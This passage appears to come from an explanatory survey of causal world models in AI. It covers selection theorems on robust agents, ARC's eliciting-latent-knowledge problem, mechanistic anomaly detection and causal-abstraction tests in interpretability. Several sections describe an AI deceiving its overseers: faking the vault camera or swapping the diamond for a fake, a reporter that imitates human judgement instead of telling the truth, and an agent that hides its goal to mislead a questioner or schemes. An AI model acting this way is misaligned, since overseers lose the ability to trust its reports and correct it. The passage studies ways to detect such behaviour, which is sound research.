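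A language model can also do just part of this work. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) uses one only to suggest directions for links that the data already support, and rejects its suggestions when the data contradict them. This makes good use of what the model has read, but requires variables with meaningful names.

All of these tasks also provide the variables. A child at a real blicket detector has to see that there are separate blocks, that one of them is on the box and that the light has come on. A model playing the text game reads that object 3 is on the machine and the light is on. Alderete and colleagues came closest to making a model find a new variable, with a box that lights up only if the objects go on in the right order. Their prompt didn't mention order, but the transcript listed the moves in sequence, in words. None of the models had to work out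 from a video of the box what the objects were, or which of their properties might matter.

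## An agent under changing conditions: when competence implies a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that if an agent does well under a wide enough range of changes to its surroundings, its behaviour must contain a causal model. It cannot be relying only on habits that involve no knowledge of causes. Someone who saw its decisions under every change could work out the causal network from them, however its designers had built or trained the agent.

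### What the theorem covers

The environment is a causal network whose variables have finitely many values and include every common cause. The agent observes some of these variables, makes one decision, and receives a utility, or score, that depends on the decision and on some of the variables. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into a decision.

The decision must not influence any variable that affects the utility. A weather forecaster meets this condition because a forecast affects the forecaster's score but not the weather. The best policy must also depend on the distribution of the variables. If one policy were best for every possible distribution, the agent could follow it and ignore the environment.

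The changes are a restricted set of interventions. A "local" intervention replaces a variable's value v with f(v), where f does not depend on any other variable. It might set the variable to a constant, add 3 to it, or swap 0 and 1. The set also includes mixtures, which choose a local intervention at random, and cases where the agent loses some of its observations. Richens and Everitt left out interventions that make one variable depend on another, because defining one without creating a loop requires already knowing the arrows in the causal graph.

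The agent is told which intervention σ applies and responds with a policy π_σ. Its regret is how far its average utility falls short of the best possible. The theorem assumes that for every σ in the set,

E[U | best policy, σ] − E[U | π_σ, σ] ≤ δ.

Suppose somebody knows the variables, the utility function and the agent's policy under every σ, but none of the arrows or probabilities. If δ = 0, they can recover the entire causal network upstream of the utility, including variables that affect the utility only through what the agent observes. If δ is small but above zero, the error in each probability grows at most in proportion to δ. The recovered network may lack some weak arrows, but it won't contain false ones.

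Like the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, this holds for almost every network. An exception is a network in which some variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average. Such a variable has no effect on the best decision, so decisions can't reveal it.

### Reading a probability from a guess

The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent earns one point for correctly guessing whether Y is 0 or 1. Y's usual mechanism gives a 1 with probability p, which the agent knows and a questioner wants to find out. The questioner tells the agent that something will force Y to 0 with probability q and will otherwise leave it alone. Y is then 1 with probability (1 − q)p, and the agent should guess 1 as long as this is above one half. It changes its guess when

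(1 − q)p = 1/2, which means p = 1/(2(1 − q)).

If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8. The questioner learns this without the agent ever stating a probability. Ten questions, each halving the range in which the switch could lie, are enough to locate it to within 0.001. (If p is below one half, the agent guesses 0 from the start, and the questioner has to force Y to 1 some of the time instead.)

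The same method can find arrows. Take the earlier example of X and Y, two fair coin tosses that agree 80% of the time, for which three networks fit the passive records equally well. Suppose an agent that knows the right network sees X and then guesses Y. The questioner runs two tests:

- *Test A.* Set X to 1. Also force Y to 0 with probability q.
- *Test B.* With probability q, set Y to 1 and leave X alone. Otherwise, set Y to 0 and X to 1. Ask for the agent's guess when it sees X = 1.

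| Network | Test A: agent stops guessing Y = 1 at | Test B: agent starts guessing Y = 1 at |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | q = 0.375 | q = 0.667 |
| Y causes X | q = 0 | q = 0.556 |
| A hidden coin causes both | q = 0 | q = 0.667 |

In test A, setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.8 only if X causes Y. If it doesn't, Y is still a fair coin toss, and even the slightest chance of a forced 0 makes 0 the better guess. In test B, setting Y to 1 makes X equal 1 with probability 0.8 if Y causes X, so the agent switches when 0.8q = 1 − q. In the other two networks, X is still a fair coin toss, so the agent switches when 0.5q = 1 − q. The two switching points together identify the network. The theorem would apply to the third network only if the questioner's list of variables included the hidden coin.

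In larger networks, the questioner works backwards from the direct causes of the utility to the causes of those causes. Surprisingly, one decision can reveal so much, including relations between variables that the agent never observes. But the proof requires many questions, because to find what affects one variable, the questioner fixes all the others in every possible combination. With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are about half a million combinations for each variable.

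### What mistakes do to the estimate

An imperfect agent may switch guesses at the wrong value of q. In the guessing game, the two guesses differ in average score by |1 − 2(1 − q)p|, and an agent with δ = 0.05 can make the wrong guess wherever this difference is at most 0.05. For p = 0.8, that range runs from q = 0.344 to q = 0.406, so the questioner's estimate of p could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84. With δ = 0.01, the estimate would lie between 0.792 and 0.808.

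The questioner misses weak arrows for the same reason. If δ = 0.05 and setting X to 1 instead of 0 raised the chance that Y = 1 from 0.78 to 0.80, the questioner could not be sure of the difference and would leave out the arrow from X to Y. Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. This shows that the procedure can be carried out with imperfect agents, though only in very small worlds.

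They also proved the converse. A causal network that includes all common causes is enough to calculate the best policy for any utility that depends on the network's variables, under any intervention of this kind, including those that change what a variable depends on. If the network's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret grows in proportion to the error. In the guessing game, an agent that believed p was 0.76 when it was really 0.8 would switch too early, at q = 0.342, and would lose at most about 0.05 points.

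So for these tasks, an agent copes well with all the interventions if and only if it has an approximately correct causal model. The orbit network could do well without Newton's law partly because nobody tested it on a sun whose mass had changed.

### Where the knowledge has to come from

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them by making random decisions. To judge their risks well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects various diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI that could adapt equally well to every such change would need the same knowledge.

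This limits what training can achieve. Suppose a disease causes a symptom, and an AI learns to diagnose the disease from a large set of patient records. Passive records don't show which of the two causes the other, so they can't be enough to produce an AI that copes with every change to the disease or the symptom. Records of symptoms from hospitals where the disease is more common could help, because a higher rate of the disease also raises the rate of the symptom.

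The designers might also have built the right causal assumptions into the system. Its policy would then contain a causal model that the system hadn't learned from its data. The theorem shows that the policy contains the causal information but doesn't show how the information got there.

An older result, the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), shows only that some optimal regulator acts as a fixed function of the system's state. Such a regulator could do the same thing in every state, so the theorem doesn't prove that anything that controls a system well must model it, although it is often cited as proof of that.

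### Agents with many goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related theorem about agents that pursue many goals in an environment that stays the same. The environment has finitely many states, and P_ss′(a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent can see the full state, has at least two actions, can eventually get from any state to any other, and follows a deterministic policy.

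A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its policy then determines an estimate of each transition probability P with an error of at most

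√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose a robot's attempts to pick up a cup work 80% of the time. It must choose between two goals, which are to succeed at most r times in 100 attempts or to succeed more than r times. It should choose the second goal when r is small and the first when r is large. It switches when r is about 80, so the switching point reveals the probability of success.

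| True probability | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

In the fourth row, the agent might succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but it must still have quite an accurate model, because such long goals are hard to achieve at all without one. In the last row, the error is small in absolute terms but nearly five times the true probability, so an agent can meet the bound and still be badly wrong about rare accidents.

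Short-sighted agents are an exception. If an agent only has to be optimal for goals about the next step, we can infer nothing about the transition probabilities from its policy. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but it would make the same choice whether the best two actions worked 99% and 1% of the time or 51% and 50%.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal depth, the agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The average error was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agent learned to handle goals of greater depth n. This suggests the method may tolerate some gaps in competence, at least in an environment this small.

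### Why transition probabilities are not a causal network

The 2025 theorem recovers a weaker model than the 2024 theorem does, although it sounds like the stronger result. Suppose a robot presses a button. One step later, a heater and its lamp are both on 80% of the time and both off the other 20%. Current from the heater might light the lamp, or the lamp's circuit might switch on the heater. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, and a robot that wants to warm the room only needs to know that pressing the button turns on the heater 80% of the time.

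The difference matters if somebody removes the lamp. The button will still warm the room if the heater powers the lamp, but not if the lamp's circuit controls the heater. If removing the lamp were one of the robot's own actions, the transition probabilities would have to include the result. Transition probabilities cover the effects of an agent's actions on the state as a whole, but can leave out how one part of the state affects another at the same moment.

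Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. For alignment, this means an agent could excel at a wide range of tasks without having the causal network that the 2024 theorem guarantees.

### Acting on the world and seeing only part of it

The forecaster's condition excludes most of what a robot does, since moving or assembling things changes the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed this condition in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They proved that agents that adapt to changing conditions must have learned the causal model even when their actions affect the outcome through other variables, and gave an algorithm for extracting the model from optimal policies. In some environments, one such agent is enough to recover the full causal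 model and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment. They also applied the results to tasks with many steps in which the agent can't observe the full state.

Researchers call results like these selection theorems because they show what an agent selected for good performance must be like. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves several such theorems that require low regret only on average over a set of goals and that also cover agents whose choices are partly random.

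Nayebi treats each choice as a bet. Suppose one option succeeds 75% of the time and the other 25%. An agent that picks the worse option with probability w has a regret of 0.667w, meaning its success rate falls short of the best possible by that fraction. If its regret is 10%, it picks the worse option 15% of the time, so it must usually know which is better. Low regret is weaker evidence of this knowledge when the odds are similar, because picking the worse option then adds little regret. Nayebi's weaker assumptions also give a weaker guarantee. In the 2025 bound, sufficiently long goals make up for almost any failure rate, whereas in Nayebi's, a given average regret can leave an error that doesn't shrink however long the goals are.

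Even exact transition probabilities aren't enough to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether a failed attempt would have worked if the robot had used its other hand. Randomised trials have the same limitation. It disappears if the current state and the action completely determine what happens next.

Nayebi's results for agents with incomplete observations matter more for learning from sensory data. Different hidden processes can lead to the same behaviour on every goal of limited depth, so good performance no longer guarantees that anyone can recover the underlying transition probabilities. To perform well, the agent must still remember enough to distinguish between past experiences that lead to clearly different predictions about future observations, provided its goals test the difference.

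An agent with a webcam must therefore remember whatever helps it predict the pixels that its goals depend on. It has to distinguish a strawberry from a photograph of one only if the two would eventually lead to different observations and some goal depends on the difference. This is consistent with Ceriscioli and Mohan, whose agents have to cope with changes to the environment itself, a much more demanding test.

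Nayebi also proves that two agents with almost no regret and no unnecessary memory must make the same distinctions between situations, though they may encode them differently. This gives some support to the idea that capable minds converge on similar concepts, but the result applies only to distinctions that matter for their shared tasks.

### Certifying part of a model

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent is competent at everything. They prove that if an agent is less than optimal and decides from the current state and goal alone, its failure rate will be arbitrarily close to 100% on some sufficiently long goals, because small weaknesses compound. For example, if an agent does one step only 99% as well as possible and a goal requires that step 500 times in a row, its chance of success is less than 1% of the best possible.

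They therefore look at one transition at a time. A shopping agent may need a very accurate idea of what happens when it submits a checkout form, while its mistakes about pages it never visits do no harm. Lu and colleagues construct goals whose best achievable success rate depends only on the transition in question. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most δ, with δ below 0.5, the error is at most

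1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

For P = 0.8, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.014, compared with 0.058 from the 2025 bound.

This seems a more useful guarantee for a real system, because it requires competence only where it matters. But the algorithm that issues the certificate takes the true transition probability as an input and checks whether that probability falls within the range that the agent's choices imply. People could therefore use it to check an agent's grasp of a critical step they already understand, but not to decide whether to trust the agent about something they don't know.

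### What this offers to alignment

Richens and Everitt see their theorem as a partial answer to the familiar worry that people will depend on AI systems that work for reasons nobody understands. They argue that people can always extract an interpretable causal model from a system that is capable and robust enough. Richens and colleagues add that the extracted model gets more accurate as agents get better at long tasks, which is also when problems such as cheating for reward become more serious. The method needs only the agent's choices, so it would work even if a company kept the network's internals secret.

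The 2024 theorem assumes that the agent is told about every intervention. The forum post *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* calls this unnatural, since real agents have to notice changes through senses that are part of the same world. One of the paper's authors replied that coping with an unannounced change is strictly harder, so any agent that can do it must also have learned a causal model.

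The reply is correct, but there may be few such agents. In the guessing game, an agent that sees nothing and isn't told q has to follow the same policy for every q, so it can't keep its regret low. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how an agent could plan without knowing what has changed, by tracking the probability of each combination of state and change. But the method represents changes as interventions on an underlying causal model, so it doesn't show how to get such a model.

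The questioner also has to supply the variables. The post's example is a language model that answers questions about health. One person might ask about sodium intake, blood pressure and stiff arteries, and another about diet, heart risk and life expectancy. Each would get a causal network of the variables they asked about, and neither network has to resemble how the model represents health internally.

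This could be an advantage, because the result would be in words that people understand. But the questioner has to describe each intervention to the agent, for example by telling it that somebody has put a strawberry on the pedestal. If the agent takes "strawberry" to mean anything that gets the button pressed, the recovered network will have that label on the wrong variable, and the pointers problem will remain in how the agent interprets the questions.

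The recovered network also covers only variables that affect the agent's utility. Suppose an AI sets a factory's production targets and its utility depends only on output. If the factory pollutes a river and the pollution never affects output or anything the AI observes, the theorem doesn't require the AI to know about the river. Side effects such as this, which nobody rewards or penalises, are among the things people would most want to find in the AI's model.

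Another assumption is that the questioner knows the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues point out that, given any two of a policy, a goal and a world model, one can work out the third. In alignment, people are often unsure of the goal. Suppose the agent in the guessing game secretly values a correct guess of 1 at 1.2 points instead of one. It would switch at q = 0.43, and a questioner who assumed equal points would conclude that p was 0.88 instead of 0.8, with nothing in the answer to reveal the error. An agent that wanted to mislead the questioner could distort the result much more.

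Finally, the theorems don't show that the agent stores a causal model anywhere. The forum post compares this with a classic result in economics that anyone with sufficiently consistent preferences can be described as maximising some utility function, even if they never think about one. In the guessing game, an agent could follow the rule "guess 0 if q is above 0.375". The number 0.8 follows from this rule, but the agent need not represent it or use it for anything else.

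A list with a separate rule for each possible intervention would soon become impossibly long, so a capable agent seems more likely to meet the bound with a compact causal model. This is an argument about efficiency that neither theorem establishes. Even if the agent has such a model, it could be spread across millions of numbers in a form nobody can read, and finding it would require looking inside the network.

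## A glider and a diamond: finding a cause inside a trained predictor

If a predictor already represents the causes that people care about, the remaining task is to find them among its internal numbers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem using an imaginary vault with a diamond inside. The report came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on alignment.

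An AI operates the vault's many locks, motors and alarms. Its core component, a predictor, takes the camera's recent video and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that would follow. People say which predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI carries out the actions this model scores highest. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, would score as well as one that stops a thief.

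To predict the video correctly after such a swap, the predictor presumably has to represent the swap in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a "reporter", an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" With a truthful reporter, people could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked. Extra cameras would also help, but a capable enough AI might fool all of them.

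### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use cases where people are sure of the answer. For example, a weak AI could run the vault, so that any tampering with the camera would be clumsy. To see what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each use a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which variables depend on which others. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the person's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country".

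The desired reporter is a "direct translator", which calculates the person's variables from the predictor's. It would find the point in space where the diamond is and check which of the person's descriptions covers that point. But training might instead produce a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video alone.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
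|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it after clumsily covering the camera | No | No |
| A plan nobody understands replaces it with a perfect fake | No | Yes |

People can reliably label only the first two rows, and the two reporters agree on those, so they get the same score in training however many such examples there are. If people mislabel some examples, the human simulator scores higher because it makes the same mistakes, as the button did with the plastic strawberries.

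This shows that the training could fail, but not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter the training would produce. They want a method that works in the worst case, so one plausible failure is enough for them to reject a proposal. For the same reason, they don't need to claim that real networks are Bayes nets. They argue that it would be strange if a reliable method failed just because the predictor worked in such a simple way.

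### Why better labels may not be enough

One improvement is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool an observer and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits the ninth. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks only the first few flaws will get the label wrong. One that imitates an observer who checks all hundred will get it right, but would still miss an attack based on some fact about transistors that no person knows.

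AI assistants could teach people enough physics to label these attacks too. But training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computation than training one that can also explain the folding to people. The predictor could then continue to model more physics than its operators had time to learn.

A more speculative idea is for people to adopt whichever Bayes net predicts best and use it to answer the questions. However, that net may have no variable for "diamond". This is the pointers problem again, and Christiano and colleagues regard this part, ontology identification, as crucial.

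The Alignment Research Center later ran a contest for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that starts with two worlds whose videos are identical, although the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both worlds, so the proposal rewards reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. That would count against a pure human simulator, but rewarding different answers doesn't by itself make them true.

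The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* narrows the task to distinguishing predictions in which the diamond stays in the vault from predictions in which somebody tampers with the cameras so that it only appears to stay. The Center's approach is to look inside the predictor for the reason it predicts that the cameras will show a diamond.

### Two sensors in the Game of Life

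The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* explains this approach with a much simpler world, the Game of Life, which is a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further right and one further down.

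Some scientists can't see the grid and don't know the rules. They have only two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal and report whether their own cell is alive. Each fires on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but it does so on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that something travels from A to B and call it a "glider", without knowing what it looks like. (A real glider needs 25 × 4 = 100 steps to cover the distance.)

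The scientists then train a model to predict the sensor readings. Suppose the model works by filling a large grid at random, with 10% of cells alive, running the rules for 1,000 steps and reading off the two cells. The glider is now somewhere inside the model, and they want to find it.

The Alignment Research Center proposes looking for a heuristic argument that explains why the model produces the pattern so often. Such an argument treats things as independent until someone points out a connection. The Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the example of estimating what fraction of the digits of π are 0. If we treat the digits as random, the best guess is a tenth. Unlike a proven result, this estimate could change if someone finds more structure in the digits.

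The simplest argument treats cells as independent at every step. On that assumption, a cell is alive with probability 10% at the start, 5% after one step and about 0.75% after two, and the probability then falls towards zero extremely fast. Cells actually die out much more slowly, because live cells cluster together. More importantly, the argument implies that A and B are independent, so it can't explain the pattern.

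A better argument adds a specific chain of events:

1. The random starting grid happens to contain a glider. A glider heading in a given direction passes through four shapes, each with five live cells, which gives a rough probability of 4 × 0.1⁵, or 0.004% per cell.
2. Nothing gets in its way. The first argument says that most cells soon die, so this is likely.
3. If the glider is on the right diagonal, the rules imply that it will reach A and then, 100 steps later, B.

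| Source of the figure | How often B fires 100 steps after A |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings | 0.01% of steps |
| Argument with independent sensors | 0.0001% |
| Argument with gliders | 0.004% |

The new estimate is still too low, partly because gliders can form after the start. But it is 40 times the old one, and it points to particular cells in the model. When the pattern occurs again, the scientists can check whether a glider formed and whether its path was clear. If both are true, the argument "captures" this case. Otherwise, something else made the sensors fire. In this small example, people could read the argument and see what a glider is. For a network with trillions of parameters, the Center wants an automatic check that nobody has to understand.

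### Look-alikes, glider guns and special cases

Other things can occasionally set off both sensors. The Center's example is an "acorn", a small pattern that grows in all directions and might reach A and B at the right times. A full explanation of the sensor readings would include acorns too, and a detector based on that explanation would classify them as gliders.

To prevent this, the scientists can require that an explanation account for at least 99.9% of the correlation between A and B in the training data. They then flag a new case if any explanation that meets this requirement doesn't cover it. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation and acorns for the other 0.01%. An explanation that leaves out acorns still meets the requirement, so the scientists flag every acorn. This works only if the training data contains few look-alikes. If acorns accounted for 1% of the correlation,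 no acceptable explanation could leave them out, so the scientists wouldn't flag them.

The same strictness can exclude genuine gliders. A glider gun is a pattern that emits a stream of gliders. Each one travels from A to B in the ordinary way, but the argument above covers only gliders that come from the random starting grid, so the scientists would flag a glider from a gun as an anomaly. They could add examples of guns to the training data, but guns may appear only in worlds where a powerful AI could also be faking the readings, in which case nobody could trust the labels.

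The scientists want to find the latest common cause of both sensors' firing, which is the glider on its way to A. The starting grid and the gun are also common causes, but they come earlier in the causal chain. The Alignment Research Center suggests looking for explanations that account for the correlation in the training data and also explain why A and B each fired in the new case. The scientists flag the new case if any such explanation fails to capture the A–B pattern in it.

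Suppose a gun emitted the glider. Any explanation of why B fired has to include a glider passing A and meeting no debris. The usual explanation of the correlation requires the same facts, so the scientists wouldn't flag the case. If one glider set off A and a different one set off B, an explanation could cover each sensor separately, so the scientists would flag it. The Center hopes this works but isn't sure. One problem is that a correlation holds across many cases, and it isn't clear what it means to explain it in a single case.

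Arguments that can be split into special cases cause a further difficulty. Any new case has some rare feature, such as a particular combination of live cells far from both sensors. Suppose this combination occurs once in a million training cases. Somebody could split the glider argument into one part for grids with the combination and another for grids without it, then drop the first part. The remaining part still accounts for about 99.9999% of the correlation but doesn't capture the new case. The same method would work on any new case, so the scientists would flag all of them.

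One possible remedy is to count an argument as still capturing a case if its reasoning never uses the condition that excludes the case. Another is to start with a single good argument and let people remove parts of it but not add conditions. The Center finds both plausible but has not worked out either in general.

Even if all this works, the method may not pick out exactly what people mean by a word. For instance, an atom-for-atom copy of a strawberry wouldn't count as a strawberry by the Center's standard, because its properties don't occur together for the usual reason.

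### What the programme has shown so far

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center turned to a goal that is easier to measure. The Center's *Competing with sampling* addresses how to estimate the chance that a network will do something catastrophic. The usual method is to try random inputs and count the catastrophes, which is impractical when they are very rare. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need around 10¹⁸ runs to find one. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately and multiply them, using about three million runs.

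The Center's conjecture, the "matching sampling principle", is roughly that such knowledge is always available. Estimating a network's average output from N random runs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. According to the principle, every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that lets an algorithm do at least as well in about the same time by reasoning from the network's structure. The Center calls such an algorithm "mechanistic" but has no formal definition of the word. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of a hundred random inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic algorithm whose explanation implied an average of 0 would count those hundred outputs but would not use them to predict the rest, unless it was given a reason why the network always outputs 1.

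The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports the main result so far, from 2026. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network made of successive layers.) For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the Center's best algorithms beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets. In some cases they matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations. For events a hundred times too rare for sampling to detect, their probability estimates were sometimes within 30% of the true value. They often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had seriously optimised them for the hardware.

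However, these networks were untrained, with random weights. The algorithms begin by treating the activity in each layer as roughly Gaussian, and training can create patterns that make this a poor approximation. The Center thinks that developing the explanation alongside the network during training might solve this, but expects it to be much harder. In 2025 it reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. The team had earlier worked on more complex models, where methods that look inside the model also beat naive sampling, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*. This work is still far from finding a diamond in a trained predictor.

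In the online discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critic doubted that an explanation of limited length would cover the right things. It would have to include any scheming by the AI, meaning secret pursuit of its own goals, but leave out countless other details, although neither the scheming nor those details affect how well the AI performs in training. A commenter who had returned to the Center replied that the Center had much clearer answers in 2026 than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

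Success also wouldn't give people a causal network they could read. The Center expects that its explanations may be as large as the neural network and just as incomprehensible, because only an algorithm has to use them.

### Matching a network to a readable model

Interpretability researchers usually work in the other direction. They write down a small causal model that a person can understand and then test whether the network implements it. The theory behind such tests is causal abstraction. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe it, there is a low-level system L, such as a network, and a high-level model H. A map τ translates states of L into states of H, and a map ω translates interventions. The two match if

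τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. Intervening in the network and then translating the result has to give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the high-level model.

Their main example is a task with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The right answer is 1 if the two numbers match in both the first pair and the second pair, or in neither. In a natural high-level model, the variable B_1 is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, and B_2 is 1 if the last two are. The answer is 1 if B_1 = B_2.

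Suppose a network has two units that calculate

h_1 = max(0, x_1 − x_2) and h_2 = max(0, x_2 − x_1).

h_1 and h_2 are both 0 if the inputs are equal, and otherwise one of them is 1. The pair of units can therefore represent B_1, with h_1 = h_2 meaning "equal". To test this, a researcher runs the network on 0, 1, 1, 1, where the first pair differs and the second doesn't, so the answer is 0. The researcher then replaces the values of h_1 and h_2 with those from a second run, on 1, 1, 0, 1, where the first pair is equal. In the high-level model, changing B_1 from 0 to 1 changes the answer to 1, so if the units represent B_1, the network should also answer 1. This swap is an interchange intervention, and the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer is the interchange-intervention accuracy. The edits to the board inside Othello-GPT were a similar test.

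Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues examined a network that had learned the task and could not find separate sets of neurons for B_1 and B_2. They did find a match after rotating the network's activity, much as someone could recover "red" and "green" from "overall brightness" and "green minus red". A method called distributed alignment search finds the rotation by adjusting it until the swaps give the right answers.

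*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that two models can match exactly under interventions without any indication of which part of one represents which variable of the other. The stricter "constructive" version of causal abstraction therefore requires each high-level variable to have its own block of low-level variables, with no overlap.

### Maps that can match anything

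Allowing a rotation raises the question of what else to allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every network matches every algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible output.
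- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

If a layer's activity identifies the input, a complicated enough map can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, it can look up a pattern of activity that produces the required answer and insert it. The swaps then succeed even if the network doesn't implement the algorithm, because the map contains it.

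Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences in which, for instance, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. With a neural network as the map, the algorithm matched 100% of swaps in language models with random weights. It also matched small trained models that had failed to learn the task, though less well.

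The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as a form of extreme overfitting. The map may be impossible to learn from limited data, or may fail on new inputs. In their own experiments, one algorithm for the equality task, which simply copies the first input before computing the answer, never rose much above 50%, even with the powerful maps. They think this was because those maps still weren't powerful enough. The complexity of the map was also somewhat informative, because simpler and simpler maps became sufficient as a language model learned the names task, and a linear map came close to a perfect match only at the end of training.

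Geiger and colleagues place the result in an older debate. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. The usual answer is to restrict the allowed maps, and Geiger and colleagues make the choice of maps an explicit part of any claim that a system implements a computation. They think generalisation and prediction are the best guides to that choice. Most researchers allow only linear maps. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a nonlinear map, although small networks trained to repeat sequences had clearly nonlinear variables. This is weaker evidence that linear maps are enough for large models than it seems, because researchers who look only with linear maps will find only linear variables.

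### False matches with simple maps

Restricting the maps to linear ones was not enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, a rule no competent English speaker follows.

An invented example shows how a model that uses normal grammar can pass a test for this rule. Suppose one internal number is −1 for "The man next to the counter" and +1 for "The woman next to the counter", and nothing later in the model uses it. A second number controls the verb, which is plural if that number is above 0. It is −0.5 for both phrases, so the model continues both with "is". A researcher then treats the sum of the two numbers as one variable and their difference as another.

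| | First number (gender) | Second number (verb) | Sum | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | is |
| The woman | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | is |
| The man, with the woman's sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | are |
| The woman, with the man's sum | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | is |

Both swaps produce the result the false rule predicts. The sum combines a number that detects gender with a number that controls the verb, although the model never connects the two. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found one in a real language model, Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear transformation of only two dimensions. They also proved that such features exist for linear maps in general under certain conditions, and for pure rotations under stricter ones.

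Nobody would believe the rule about verbs, but the second example is more worrying because other researchers had proposed it as a plausible part of how a model adds. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sutter and colleagues found a "carry" variable that scored well on the swap test. Replacing its value with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. But when they removed the two dimensions containing this variable, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before.

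That is slightly worse than removing two random dimensions, and models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the test isn't conclusive. The positions of ordinary inputs provide further evidence. For genuine number agreement, ordinary sentences already lay in the region of activity that produces the matching verb form, singular or plural. For the carry variable, sums with and without a carry both lay in a region where the answer stayed the same, and only the artificial swaps moved them out of it.

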